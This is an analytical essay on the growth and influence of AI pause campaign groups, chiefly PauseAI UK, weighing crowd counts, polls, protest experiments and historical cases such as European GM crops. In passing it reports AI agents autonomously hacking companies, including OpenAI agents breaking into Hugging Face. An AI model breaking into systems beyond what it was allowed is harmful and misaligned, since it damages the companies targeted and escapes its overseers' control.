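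PauseAI UK's most direct link to legislation is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that the group drafted and Mohamed, an independent MP, tabled. He also asked for the group's help when he was due to question ministers. Another MP the group approached didn't table its amendment but stayed in touch. An independent MP's amendment has little chance without government support, so this is evidence that the group has access to MPs, but not that it has changed the law.

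Someone else proposed a "kill-switch" amendment to the same bill, to protect critical infrastructure from autonomous AI. After an AI system carried out a hack autonomously, the proposer wrote in PoliticsHome urging the House of Lords to take the idea forward in the autumn, which suggests that the Commons had not adopted it. It isn't clear whether any campaign group was involved, and the hack was probably more persuasive than a campaign briefing.

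The effects in the United States are no easier to trace. PauseAI US held letter-writing workshops about SB 1047, which California's legislature passed but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The group's lobbying in April 2026 may have won some support for Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill, but it can't have prompted the bill, which the senators had introduced the previous September.

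### What can older protests tell us?

The pause groups are too new to have much of a record, so Charlie Harrison looked at older movements in two 2023 studies. He wrote them during a summer research programme and disclosed that he had taken part in several AI protests.

For the more thorough study, Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe and surveyed six historians. In the mid-1980s most Europeans had hardly heard of the technology. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, and supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products. From 1999 to 2002, Europe approved no new GM crops.

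Some of this is encouraging for small groups. Harrison found no GM protests of tens of thousands of people in the late 1990s, and some of the best-publicised protests were tiny stunts. The public also turned against GM food without a GM disaster. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, though unrelated to GM crops, made people uneasy about what scientists and companies were doing to food and animals. Campaigners who had been organising since the 1980s were ready to use that unease.

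But the GM campaigners had advantages that the pause groups lack. Green parties sat in several European governments, and a country could ban a crop without waiting for a treaty. Supermarkets could also drop GM ingredients at little cost. Harrison thought similar consumer pressure would have little effect on AI companies, because they were not building their models for short-term profit. He concluded that protests might conceivably bring about an American pause but that the lack of political allies outweighed the reasons for hope. The pause groups have more allies now, including the sponsors of the American bill to ban superintelligence, but none of them can enact a pause.

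One reader objected that Europe's restrictions on GM crops had been a mistake, and Harrison agreed that Europe had over-regulated them. This doesn't affect his conclusions about tactics, but a protest can succeed even when its demands are mistaken.

In the other study, Harrison examined several cases in which governments or researchers held back a technology and people had campaigned for them to do so. Apart from the GM case, he spent only a few hours on each. He then estimated the protesters' contribution:

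contribution = chance of restraint with protests − chance of restraint without them

Harrison's original formula calculated the protests' contribution to an event by subtracting the chance of it happening without them from 100 percent. A reader pointed out that an event wasn't necessarily certain just because it happened. If protests raise the chance of a ban from 40 to 60 percent, they contribute 20 percentage points, but the original formula would give them 60. Harrison changed the definition, but it isn't clear whether he also re-estimated every figure, so some may still be too high.

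| Restraint | Protesters' estimated contribution, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Britain's stronger climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment related to dimming sunlight | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to new GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British experiment related to dimming sunlight | 10–30 |
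| Germany's exit from nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear arms treaties after Reagan's change of course | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons, 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons programme, 1960s | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |

These figures are one person's informed guesses. Harrison also chose cases where restraint had happened, so the figures don't show how often protests fail. Another reader suggested an opposite bias, that people may forget a successful protest if the technology it stopped later seems bound to have failed anyway.

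If the estimates are roughly right, they are discouraging for a treaty, because those for international agreements are among the smallest. The largest is for a government that sped up its existing climate policy, and the next largest is for a university that called off a test flight. Harrison thought that universities give way more easily than companies with large investments, and that the best time for AI protests might have been the 2010s, when universities still dominated AI research. The AI safety field was avoiding publicity at that time.

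By the same formula, if Google was already 90 percent likely to give the institute early access to Gemini 3, the Google campaign can't have raised that likelihood by more than 10 percentage points.

### Is AI too valuable for the comparison to work?

One critic argued that none of Harrison's cases involved companies willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that governments considered uniquely important for competitiveness. He thought AI was more like the railways. He also worried that politicians who merely responded to public anxiety would restrict useful AI without preventing dangerous AI. He wanted campaigners to direct politicians to the scientists instead.

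Harrison replied that a lot of money and power had been at stake in his cases too. Extending the life of Germany's nuclear plants would have earned energy companies about €73 billion in extra profits, but the government closed them anyway. Some Swedish politicians had seen nuclear weapons as vital to national security. But he accepted that AI was more strategically important than any of his examples.

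The objection has become stronger since 2023. Harrison believed then that AI companies were probably spending no more on lobbying than biotechnology companies had in the 1990s, and he valued OpenAI at around $30 billion. So much American wealth now depends on AI shares that a pause would threaten many voters' savings as well as a few companies' profits. The objection has much less force against modest demands, such as asking Google to publish a safety report on time rather than three weeks late, because meeting them would not threaten anyone's pension.

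### Experiments on protest

Researchers can test whether protests change public opinion, and in which direction, by randomly giving people different accounts of a protest and comparing their opinions afterward.

In *Does Violent Protest Backfire?* (2018), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg asked about 800 people to read about a clash between white nationalists and anti-racist counter-protesters, and varied which side was violent. When the anti-racists were violent, readers thought them less reasonable, supported them less, and supported the white nationalists more. Violence by the white nationalists made little difference, apparently because readers already thought them unreasonable.

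The pause groups practise nonviolence, so this experiment doesn't apply to their ordinary protests. It is more relevant to the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026. If the public blames the movement for such attacks, the pause groups probably have more to lose than an unpopular movement would, because many people sympathise with their demand and few have formed an opinion of the groups themselves.

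The same three researchers later studied the radical flank effect, which is the help or harm that a movement's more extreme groups do to its moderate ones. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people in total, one on animal rights and one on climate change. In each experiment, the description of the moderate group stayed the same, while the movement's other group was radical in only some versions. Readers supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. Radical demands did not produce the effect.

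This suggests that Stop AI's blockades could make PauseAI look more reasonable, but its demand to destroy existing models would not. It also casts some doubt on the idea that Yudkowsky's talk of airstrikes made a six-month pause easier to accept. But in the six experiments that critics of protest cite, extreme tactics usually hurt the cause itself. Both results can be true, because a blockade could improve PauseAI's reputation while reducing support for the pause it wants.

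Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50 to 53 percent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. But everybody in Britain was exposed to the same news, so the study had no comparison group and can't rule out other causes.

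Experiments on AI protests are hard to find. The Existential Risk Observatory, Otto Barten's group in the Netherlands, has tested the effect of media coverage and found that people who see coverage of extinction risk become more supportive of a pause. This supports the campaigners' belief that their message can persuade, but it isn't evidence about whether protests are a good way to deliver it.

### Do these results apply to very small protests?

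Everyone in an experiment reads about the protest, but hardly anybody hears about a real protest by 25 people. Suppose that reading about a lawful protest raised support for a pause by 5 percentage points, a generous guess, and that one British adult in 200 read about it. National support would rise by 0.025 percentage points. To distinguish that from chance, pollsters would have to survey about 32 million people before the protest and another 32 million after it. Unchanged polls after a small protest are therefore almost no evidence about whether it persuaded the people who noticed it.

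The radical flank effect also depends on people being able to tell the groups apart. Most people in Britain had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth had been around for decades. But even people who follow AI safety have confused Stop AI with PauseAI. Someone who has just learned that AI protesters exist may think they all belong to one group. If so, a Stop AI blockade would hurt PauseAI's image instead of improving it. This could change as the groups become better known.

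People have had less time to form firm opinions about AI than about animal rights or climate change, so first impressions might help or hurt the pause groups more than they would an older movement.

Comparing places where rain reduced protest turnout with places that stayed dry could give better evidence. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag and colleagues did this for the first big Tea Party rallies of 2009, using similar American districts. Rain kept people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics. Where the weather was good, the movement grew stronger, Republicans won more votes the following year, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. Researchers could try the same with the nationwide American AI protest of October 2026, but they would need enough local protests, with enough people at each, for rain to make a measurable difference.

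## How fast have the groups grown?

PauseAI's first British protest, in May 2023, drew two people. About 1,000 marched through London with PauseAI UK on 21 November 2026. That is a 500-fold increase in three and a half years, but almost any later crowd would be a large increase from two. Organisers supplied most of the counts for the protests in between.

### Who counted the crowds?

The November march went from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, put the crowd at close to a thousand, most of them young. Mills gives the same figure and adds that PauseAI described the rally as its largest so far. Neither says who counted the crowd. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, reported from London for the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, mentions only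 "hundreds", which could mean 400 or 900.

Estimates for the joint march of 28 February 2026 differ even more. PauseAI (2026) announced that more than 300 people took part, while its partner Pull the Plug estimated 500. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a media volunteer remembered marching with "thousands". Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, explained in the comments on *One year of PauseAI UK* that nobody could see the whole crowd at once. His figures are meant to count the most people present at any one time, so they leave out people who came late or went home early. He considered the figure of 300 highly uncertain but reasonably conservative.

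PauseAI has claimed several times to set a record for the largest AI safety protest, though that doesn't take many people in such a young movement. Its campaigners advertised the October 2023 protests in *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, and PauseAI used much the same words for its DeepMind protest in June 2025 and for the February march.

San Francisco's crowds have not grown so steadily. Holly Elmore counted 25 people outside Meta in September 2023. *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (Dada, 2026) reported nearly 200 at the Stop the AI Race march in March 2026. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported about two dozen protesters outside a technology conference that September, about as many as Elmore had attracted three years earlier. The timing probably reduced turnout, since the rally was on a Thursday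 morning, while the July march that Sloan joined was on a Saturday.

Membership is harder to track because PauseAI keeps changing what it reports. In a September 2025 newsletter, PauseAI claimed over 600 members, chapters in 13 countries and more than 700 signatures on its public statement. By the summer of 2026, da Rui and Fournes wrote of "thousands of supporters and volunteers" in more than 15 countries. A supporter may have done much less than a member, so these figures don't give a growth rate. PauseAI (2026) reported that a petition before the Indian AI summit had reached 1,000 signatures by 12 February 2026.

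PauseAI coordinated protests in 13 countries in May 2024. The number of countries has changed little since, so most of its growth has probably come from places where it already had volunteers.

| Date | What | Number | Source | Organisers' own figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2023 | Crowd, London | 2 | Miller, in Foot | Yes |
| 23 May 2023 | Crowd, Brussels | 7 or 5 | Meindertsma; Volpicelli | Yes; no |
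| 29 September 2023 | Crowd, San Francisco | 25 | Elmore | Yes |
| November 2023 | Crowd, PauseAI UK | About 20 | Reader's estimate in *One year of PauseAI UK* | No, but based on the organisers' chart |
| May 2024 | Crowd, PauseAI UK | About 20 | The same reader | No, but based on the organisers' chart |
| May 2024 | Countries with protests | 13 | PauseAI | Yes |
| Before June 2025 | Largest crowd, PauseAI UK | Fewer than 50 | *One year of PauseAI UK* | Yes |
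| 30 June 2025 | Crowd, London | About 75 | The same reader | No |
| September 2025 | Members | Over 600 | PauseAI | Yes |
| September 2025 | Countries with chapters | 13 | PauseAI | Yes |
| 12 February 2026 | Petition signatures | 1,000 | PauseAI | Yes |
| 28 February 2026 | Crowd, London | About 300, or 500 | PauseAI UK; Pull the Plug | Yes |
| March 2026 | Crowd, San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Dada | Not stated |
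| Mid-2026 | Applications to volunteer | About 200 a month | PauseAI | Yes |
| Mid-2026 | Countries with a presence | More than 15 | da Rui and Fournes | Yes |
| September 2026 | New sign-ups, PauseAI UK | "Tens of thousands" | Foot | Not stated |
| 17 September 2026 | Crowd, San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez | Not stated |
| 21 November 2026 | Crowd, London | About 1,000, or "hundreds" | CiudadCCS and Mills; Anadolu Ajansı | Not stated |
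| 5 December 2026 | Crowd, London (Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion) | Hundreds | Mills | Not stated |

### Do the protests double every seven months?

In June 2026 PauseAI UK wrote that attendance at its protests had doubled approximately every seven months since the group began. It called the growth "(very) roughly exponential". Two crowds and their dates are enough to calculate a doubling time:

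doubling time = months between the protests ÷ log₂(later crowd ÷ earlier crowd)

Growth from 20 people in November 2023 to 300 in February 2026 is a 15-fold increase, or 3.9 doublings (log₂ 15). It took 28 months, or 7.1 months per doubling, which is almost exactly PauseAI UK's figure. Other start and end points give quite different doubling times, shown here in months.

| Starting point | To February 2026, if 300 came | To February 2026, if 500 came | To November 2026, if 1,000 came |
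|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, 2 people | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| November 2023, 20 people | 7.1 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| May 2024, 20 people | 5.5 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| June 2025, 75 people | 4.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| February 2026, 300 people | – | – | 5.0 |
| February 2026, 500 people | – | – | 8.7 |

The doubling times range from 2.9 to 8.7 months, and most are shorter than PauseAI UK claimed. They are also fragile. In the first row, one more person at King's Cross in 2023, making three, would raise the doubling time to February 2026 from 4.6 to 5.0 months. The 200 people in dispute at the February march make about as much difference.

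Choosing 500 for the February crowd makes growth look faster before February and slower afterwards. If the November crowd was also 500, which would fit Anadolu's "hundreds", the protests did not grow between February and November.

Michaël Trazzi, the filmmaker who had gone on hunger strike outside DeepMind, objected to the seven-month figure for another reason. PauseAI UK had said that it and Pull the Plug had equal numbers at the February march, so only about 150 of the marchers were there to demand a pause. Counting only them raises the doubling time from November 2023 from 7.1 to 9.6 months.

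Miller replied that 150 was a bit low, because PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug and many people came for both groups. A lower starting figure also makes PauseAI's later growth look faster. PauseAI held the November march without Pull the Plug, so going from 150 people to 1,000 would mean its turnout had doubled about every three months.

Sign-up counts avoid some of this problem because PauseAI UK collected them itself. Trazzi recalled more than 100 sign-ups for the June 2025 protest and found 227 for the February march, which implies a doubling time of at least 6.7 months. These figures are probably the best support for the original claim, though they cover only two events.

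Trazzi also doubted that the growth was exponential. He summarised the crowds demanding a pause as roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150 over two and a half years, although the 40 seems inconsistent with the 75 he gave for June 2025 in the same comment. A doubling time can be calculated from any two crowds of different sizes, even if attendance stayed flat for months and then jumped.

Miller accepted most of this. He said he had used the seven-month figure to show that the protests were growing and that the growth was speeding up, and had not meant it to be precise. He had told the press in February that "every protest we hold is bigger than the last", but the protest of February 2025 was unusually small. Miller said he had been busy and had put far less work into organising it, and that attendance always depends strongly on that work.

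Miller began spending most of his time on PauseAI UK around June 2025, shortly before the crowds started to grow quickly. Some of the acceleration may come from the one-time change of gaining a nearly full-time organiser. Further growth would depend on hiring more people, and in June 2026 PauseAI UK was struggling to pay its existing staff.

### How long until the crowds are huge?

PauseAI UK has described a scenario in which its protests keep doubling until a serious but survivable AI disaster alarms the public. In this scenario, a million people then march on Westminster, and the prime minister has to open negotiations on a pause.

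Trazzi pointed out that if the protests doubled every seven months from 300 people, they would reach only about 10,000 by February 2029, the date he took from a forecast of when AI might outperform top human experts. The disaster would have to make the crowd another hundred times larger to reach that million.

Even from the larger crowd of November 2026, growing from 1,000 protesters to a million would take ten doublings. At seven months per doubling, the protests would reach a million in the autumn of 2032. At 5.0 months, the faster of the two rates since February, they would reach it in early 2031, and at 8.7 months in early 2034. Many campaigners fear that superintelligence will arrive before any of these dates.

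Trazzi put the chance of the whole scenario at about 0.5 percent. He multiplied a 50 percent chance that the trend continues, a 10 percent chance of a large enough disaster, and a 10 percent chance that a government responds to the protest. Miller objected that the last two are not independent, since a government is much more likely to act after a disaster. He put the chance of such a disaster at 30 percent and called the chance of a response after it "fairly high". If that means 50 percent, the same multiplication gives 7.5 percent. Neither man had much to base these numbers on, and both calculations leave out whether crowds that size would gather without PauseAI.

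PauseAI UK also hopes to have 10,000 dedicated volunteers who lobby on every AI policy. In June 2026 it had about 20 volunteers who regularly helped behind the scenes. Even if that number doubled as fast as the protests supposedly do, it would take a little over five years to reach 10,000. Counting anyone who gives five hours a month as a dedicated volunteer, Miller gave the group a 20 percent chance of reaching 10,000 before AI transforms the world, or about 50 percent if it had ten staff.

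He expects growth to depend on AI's progress rather than on how much time passes. PauseAI UK imagines that each person needs a certain amount of evidence before worrying about superhuman AI, and that these thresholds form a bell curve across the population. As AI improves, more people reach their threshold.

A bell curve doesn't produce steady doubling by itself. If the evidence advances one standard deviation at a time, starting with the most easily worried people, the share who are worried goes from 0.13 percent to 2.3, then 16, then 50. The first step multiplies the share by 17 and the last by only 3, so the evidence would have to build up faster and faster to keep the doubling time constant. The curve also describes how many people worry, and only a small and possibly changing fraction of them will go to a protest.

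### The surge of September 2026

For a fortnight in September 2026, the evidence seemed to build up very fast. Foot attributes a surge in support for PauseAI UK to stories about rogue AI agents hacking companies and to warnings of a 10 percent chance of human extinction. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. Then an Anthropic researcher publicly put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). Foot's article instead says "by the end of the decade", which is easy to confuse with "within a decade" but much more frightening, because it would leave only about four years.

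On 12 September, IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that more than 70 British parliamentarians were pressing the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards on superintelligence. Three days later, campaigners protested outside Downing Street, and Burnham's deputy, Louise Haigh, told the annual trade union congress that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of the technology.

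Miller told Foot that PauseAI UK had grown fairly steadily for three years, but that "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". He said huge numbers of people were joining for the first time. He gave much of the credit to Jacob Coxon, who had publicly said that AI researchers sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by 2030.

Foot reports that tens of thousands signed up within days, but does not say where the figure came from or what people signed. If the number was at least 20,000, it was more than 25 times the number of signatures PauseAI's statement had attracted worldwide a year earlier. At the mid-2026 rate, it would take eight years for that many people to apply to volunteer. So most of them probably did something quick, such as entering an email address.

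PauseAI's leaders had been hoping for a moment like this. Da Rui and Fournes use "moment of the whirlwind", a phrase from the activists Mark and Paul Engler, for an event that suddenly brings a movement far more people than it normally has. They argue that only an existing movement can turn such a moment into political change. But PauseAI was already short of money and had more volunteers than it could absorb.

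September's surge of tens of thousands of sign-ups is barely visible in the size of the next big march, on 21 November, which reportedly drew 1,000 people. PauseAI UK's protests had been doubling in size every seven months. If 300 people came in February, the same growth would have brought about 710 to the November march, 290 fewer than reported. If 500 came in February, it would have brought nearly 1,200, more than reported. Even if every marcher had signed up in September, no more than one in 20 of the new supporters came.

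This test may be too harsh, because many of them presumably live far from London and some may have helped in other ways. PauseAI UK could give a better answer by reporting how many of September's recruits had written to an MP or attended a local meeting by the end of the year. The group did meet the goal it set in June of holding a protest at least twice as large as February's, but barely if 500 people came in February.

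The excitement did not draw large crowds everywhere. About two dozen people rallied in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, two days after the protest at Downing Street.

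## Does their growth show a demand that had gone unmet?

Many people may already have wanted somebody to act on AI risk but had nothing to do themselves, because the safety field's norms favored working quietly. The pause groups may have grown by giving these people a way to act. If so, the field's caution did harm, because a public movement could have started years earlier.

Each step of this argument, if true, should have left different evidence. If many people wanted action, early polls should show it, and people should raise the danger unprompted. If norms of keeping quiet left them idle, recruits should remember being worried and looking for something to do, but finding nothing. If the groups grew by giving these people a way to act, turnout should have jumped soon after the first protests and slowed once everyone who had been waiting had joined.

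### Majorities in the polls, dozens in the street

Early polls found support for a pause. In the week after the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter, YouGov asked American adults about a pause on AI research, and 58 to 61 percent supported one, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and found 51 percent support. In August, 58 percent supported a six-month pause.

Recent American polls with the same question are hard to find. The nearest is from October 2026, when Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the speed was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. A few weeks earlier, CBS News had found in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. So most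 Americans seem to have wanted slower development in both years, though that is a milder position than supporting a pause.

Britain allows a better comparison with turnout. In ControlAI's 2023 YouGov poll, 60 percent of British respondents supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Perrigo (2025) reported on a later YouGov poll in *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI*. The same share of that poll's 2,344 respondents wanted to ban the development of such systems, according to Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*.

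Dividing the number of supporters by the size of a march shows how few of them turned up:

supporters per marcher = adults × share in favour ÷ people at the march

Britain has about 55 million adults, so 60 percent is 33 million people. The table uses that figure throughout, although the second poll came well before the two marches of 2026.

| PauseAI UK protest | Approximate crowd | Supporters of a ban per marcher |
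|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 20 | 1,650,000 |
| June 2025 | 75 | 440,000 |
| February 2026 | 300 | 110,000 |
| November 2026 | 1,000 | 33,000 |

The crowds grew fifty-fold. Support started at 60 percent and couldn't have doubled, so a change in opinion explains very little of this growth. Supporters became much more likely to turn up, and anyone who argues that demand had gone unmet has to explain why they took so long to do so.

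One reason may be that much of the support was shallow. In one survey, researchers asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, without suggesting answers. About 9 percent mentioned AI, compared with 58 percent for climate change and 42 percent for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Nine percent of adults is about 5 million people, or about 5,000 for each person who marched in November 2026. When YouGov asked about AI directly, 75 percent of Britons were concerned that it could eventually threaten humanity, but only 29 percent were very concerned.

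Many people can also hardly have been waiting for a chance to object, because they didn't know what AI labs were trying to build. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reported that 40 percent of British adults were unaware that leading labs aimed to create superintelligence. Only 21 percent thought creating it was a good idea.

Crowds stayed in the dozens for two years, though a backlog of unmet demand should have produced a jump. Those who think the demand existed can reply that hardly anyone had heard of the protests. If one British adult in 200 knew about the protest of November 2023, then only about 165,000 supporters of a ban knew about it, and roughly one in 8,000 of them came. The low turnout would then be weaker evidence against unmet demand.

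This reply is weaker for people who did know, such as readers of the forums where Alistair Stewart advertised the first London protest. Only one person joined him. There was some unmet demand online, since Nik Samoylov's messaging group had more than 160 members in 2023, but that amounts to hundreds of people worldwide.

The clearest evidence of unmet demand comes from much later. In mid-2026, before the September surge, more people wanted to volunteer for PauseAI than it had the money and organisers to take on. By then, though, nobody in the AI safety field could have kept them away by staying quiet. The old norms may still have had an indirect effect if they made the field's large funders reluctant to pay for organisers.

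### Did the demand come later?

A rival explanation is that most of the demand didn't exist in 2023, and that AI progress and a series of alarming incidents created it. Recruits' stories give this some support.

Benjamin Schmidt, a 30-year-old German activist, had thought about superintelligence as a computer science student ten or twelve years earlier. According to Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026), he expected it in 50 years at the earliest. He assumed that nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they couldn't control, and that if somebody did, others would deal with it. ChatGPT and then AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, convinced him that the danger was close. He gave up his doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign.

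His story is much like Joep Meindertsma's, who had also read about the danger for years and left it to others. Both men became willing to act when they changed their minds about how soon the danger would arrive. Neither describes looking for a protest group in the 2010s and failing to find one.

Laiba Rehman, a student in 2026, was probably still at school when ChatGPT came out, so she could hardly have been part of a demand that had built up before then. She was studying astrophysics at the University of Leicester and had taken up biology in the hope of extending human life when, as Huck reports, she became convinced that AI could kill everyone before she had the chance to grow old. She put her degree on hold, volunteered for PauseAI and helped to organise an emergency protest in September 2026.

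Three people who let journalists write about them, including Meindertsma, can't represent a thousand marchers. PauseAI could easily settle the question during the one-to-one call it offers each new volunteer, by asking when the person first wanted to do something about AI and whether they had looked for a group at the time. If most of those who joined in 2026 had been looking since 2023 or earlier, the argument that demand had gone unmet would be well supported, but if most had started to worry that summer, the demand was new.

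Two rounds of warnings allow a rough comparison. In May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement. PauseAI already existed, so anyone the statement frightened had a group to join, but crowds remained tiny. In September 2026 people from inside the companies warned the public again, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AI might kill everyone and that "we need to slow down". This time tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK.

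People had a warning and somewhere to go on both occasions, so neither can explain the difference. By 2026, though, AI agents had broken into real companies, and the forecasts were of disaster within a few years. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* links the rise in concern to that week's warnings. PauseAI had also had three years to become better known and learn how to run a protest, so the comparison doesn't rule out that the group itself contributed.

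The quiet norms may still have mattered, perhaps mainly by keeping people from becoming worried rather than by leaving many worried people with nothing to do. Both Schmidt and Meindertsma had assumed that others were dealing with the problem, and a field that rarely spoke to the public did little to correct that impression. Preventing worry would also be a serious harm, but it would mean that the demand was missing rather than unmet. Polls from before 2023 can't show how many people an earlier campaign would have persuaded.

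### Were the early members insiders?

The quiet norms could only directly restrain people who knew about them, and most of those people worked in AI safety or moved in its circles. Several founders came from that group. So there may have been some unmet demand inside the field and very little among the public.

Holly Elmore and Joseph Miller both knew the field before they began to protest, which fits this version well. If they were typical, the early groups relied on a small number of people who were already convinced, and later growth had to come from other people.

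Yearly records of members' backgrounds would test this. If a large share of members in 2023 had earlier ties to AI safety or effective altruism, and a much smaller share did by 2026, that would suggest the groups first drew on people already in the field and then reached a new public. If the share was low from the beginning, that would support the broader argument that public demand had gone unmet.

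The British group has many first-time campaigners, but that doesn't establish whether there was an unmet demand, because a first-time campaigner could be an AI engineer who has been reading about human extinction for ten years.

Even within the field, the evidence for a large unmet demand is poor. Its members had a protest group to join from 2023, but most stayed away because they had objections to protesting.

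### Did donors manufacture the protests?

Some critics doubt that the protests express any independent demand. Eastman (2026) mocked the September 2026 demonstrations in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, an article on the conservative American blog Legal Insurrection. It described the crowd outside OpenAI and Anthropic as "a small but vocal contingent". By that description, any effort to manufacture the protest drew few people.

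PauseAI's small budget makes large-scale manufacture unlikely. Growth also doesn't follow money very well. PauseAI US budgets more than twice as much a year as its British counterpart. An organiser of the American protests reported that turnout in San Francisco had been roughly constant, at 25 to 40 people, while London's crowds later grew to about 1,000. (The American group spends much of its effort on Congress, so this isn't a clean test of what money does for turnout.)

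The timing also doesn't fit well with the idea that donors drove the growth. PauseAI UK was short of money in June 2026, and its biggest surge in sign-ups came in September, after a week of frightening news rather than after new grants.

A more reasonable version of the charge is that donations may have helped London's crowds grow by letting Miller organise nearly full-time. Pull the Plug also invited supporters to book buses to its December march and pay what they could. Subsidised transport and paid organisers are common in protest movements, and they help people do what they already want to do. The demand would look manufactured only if many marchers took money to attend, or if turnout collapsed as soon as a grant ended. Nothing so far suggests the first, and the second would be easy to check in the groups' accounts.

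Foot reports that some sceptics saw the September warnings as marketing by AI companies or as manoeuvring between the United States and China. Miller found this "totally understandable" but pointed out that many leading scientists agree about the risk. Even if a company exaggerated the danger to make its product seem powerful, the people it frightened would genuinely want to act, though the company would have helped create that wish.

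### Do large movements begin with small protests?

The last rival explanation is that the public demand is real but the small groups did little to reveal it. In an online discussion, one supporter of PauseAI claimed that small protests were the only way to get to big ones. A sceptic who had taken part in campaigns for internet freedom and against a railway station in Germany recalled that in both cases organisers had gone straight to large protests after heavy media coverage. The sceptic thought that a movement without substantial growth for many months was unlikely to start growing later.

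Others replied that the railway protests drew on a long history of environmental campaigning in southern Germany. One participant recalled that the Fukushima nuclear accident led to mass protests in Germany, which already had a strong movement, but to almost nothing in some other countries. On this view, small groups are useful mainly because they prepare for a shock.

The sceptic's forecast has been wrong in London, where PauseAI's crowds stayed about the same size for months before they grew. It has held up much better in San Francisco. That city had just as much early protest, but only about two dozen people turned out in October 2026, so years of small protests don't guarantee a large one.

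Irreplaceable, an American nonprofit, is an example of the faster route. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded it, and it launched in August 2026. About two months later, on 20 October, activists across 50 American cities and college campuses joined its walkout, according to KQED. It moved so fast because its founders and partners already had members, mailing lists and experience.

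The earlier groups had some part in the walkout. Max Blair of Stop the AI Race spoke at the San Francisco rally, and Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Stop the AI Race and David Krueger's group Evitable among its 18 partners, but not PauseAI US. The walkout might well have happened without the small protests of 2023 and 2024, but perhaps with a different demand and less talk of extinction.

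To judge how much the small groups contributed, researchers could compare towns with similar levels of concern about AI, some with an active PauseAI chapter before September 2026 and some without. If the towns with chapters later sent many more marchers per head, that would suggest early organising raised turnout. Researchers would also need to ask marchers how they heard about the event, since hearing from a friend in the local group would favour the organisers, and seeing it on the news would favour the sceptic.

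### What did the crowds of autumn 2026 want?

Many of the people now protesting about AI have reasons other than extinction, so "action on AI" is not the single demand assumed so far. Four protests within seven weeks had quite different purposes.

| Protest | Turnout | Demand | Prominent concerns | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkout in American cities and campuses, 20 October | About two dozen outside OpenAI; no national total | Freeze AI development until the public and Congress set rules | Corporate power, jobs, climate, surveillance, extinction | KQED |
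| Edinburgh, 14 November | Over 6,000, by the organisers' count | Stop planned AI data centres | Energy bills, climate, local communities | Friends of the Earth Scotland |
| PauseAI in London, 21 November | About 1,000 | Moratorium on advanced AI | Safety and democratic control | Mills |
| Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion in London, 5 December | Hundreds | Regulation of AI and limits on data centres | Corporate power, environment, misinformation, surveillance | Mills |

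The October walkout came closest to joining the two kinds of demand. Its organisers asked for a freeze and opened their web page with warnings from inside the AI companies, including Gao's and Coxon's. They then accused the companies of already stealing people's work, destroying jobs, harming the climate and spying on communities. Outside OpenAI, KQED quoted placards reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

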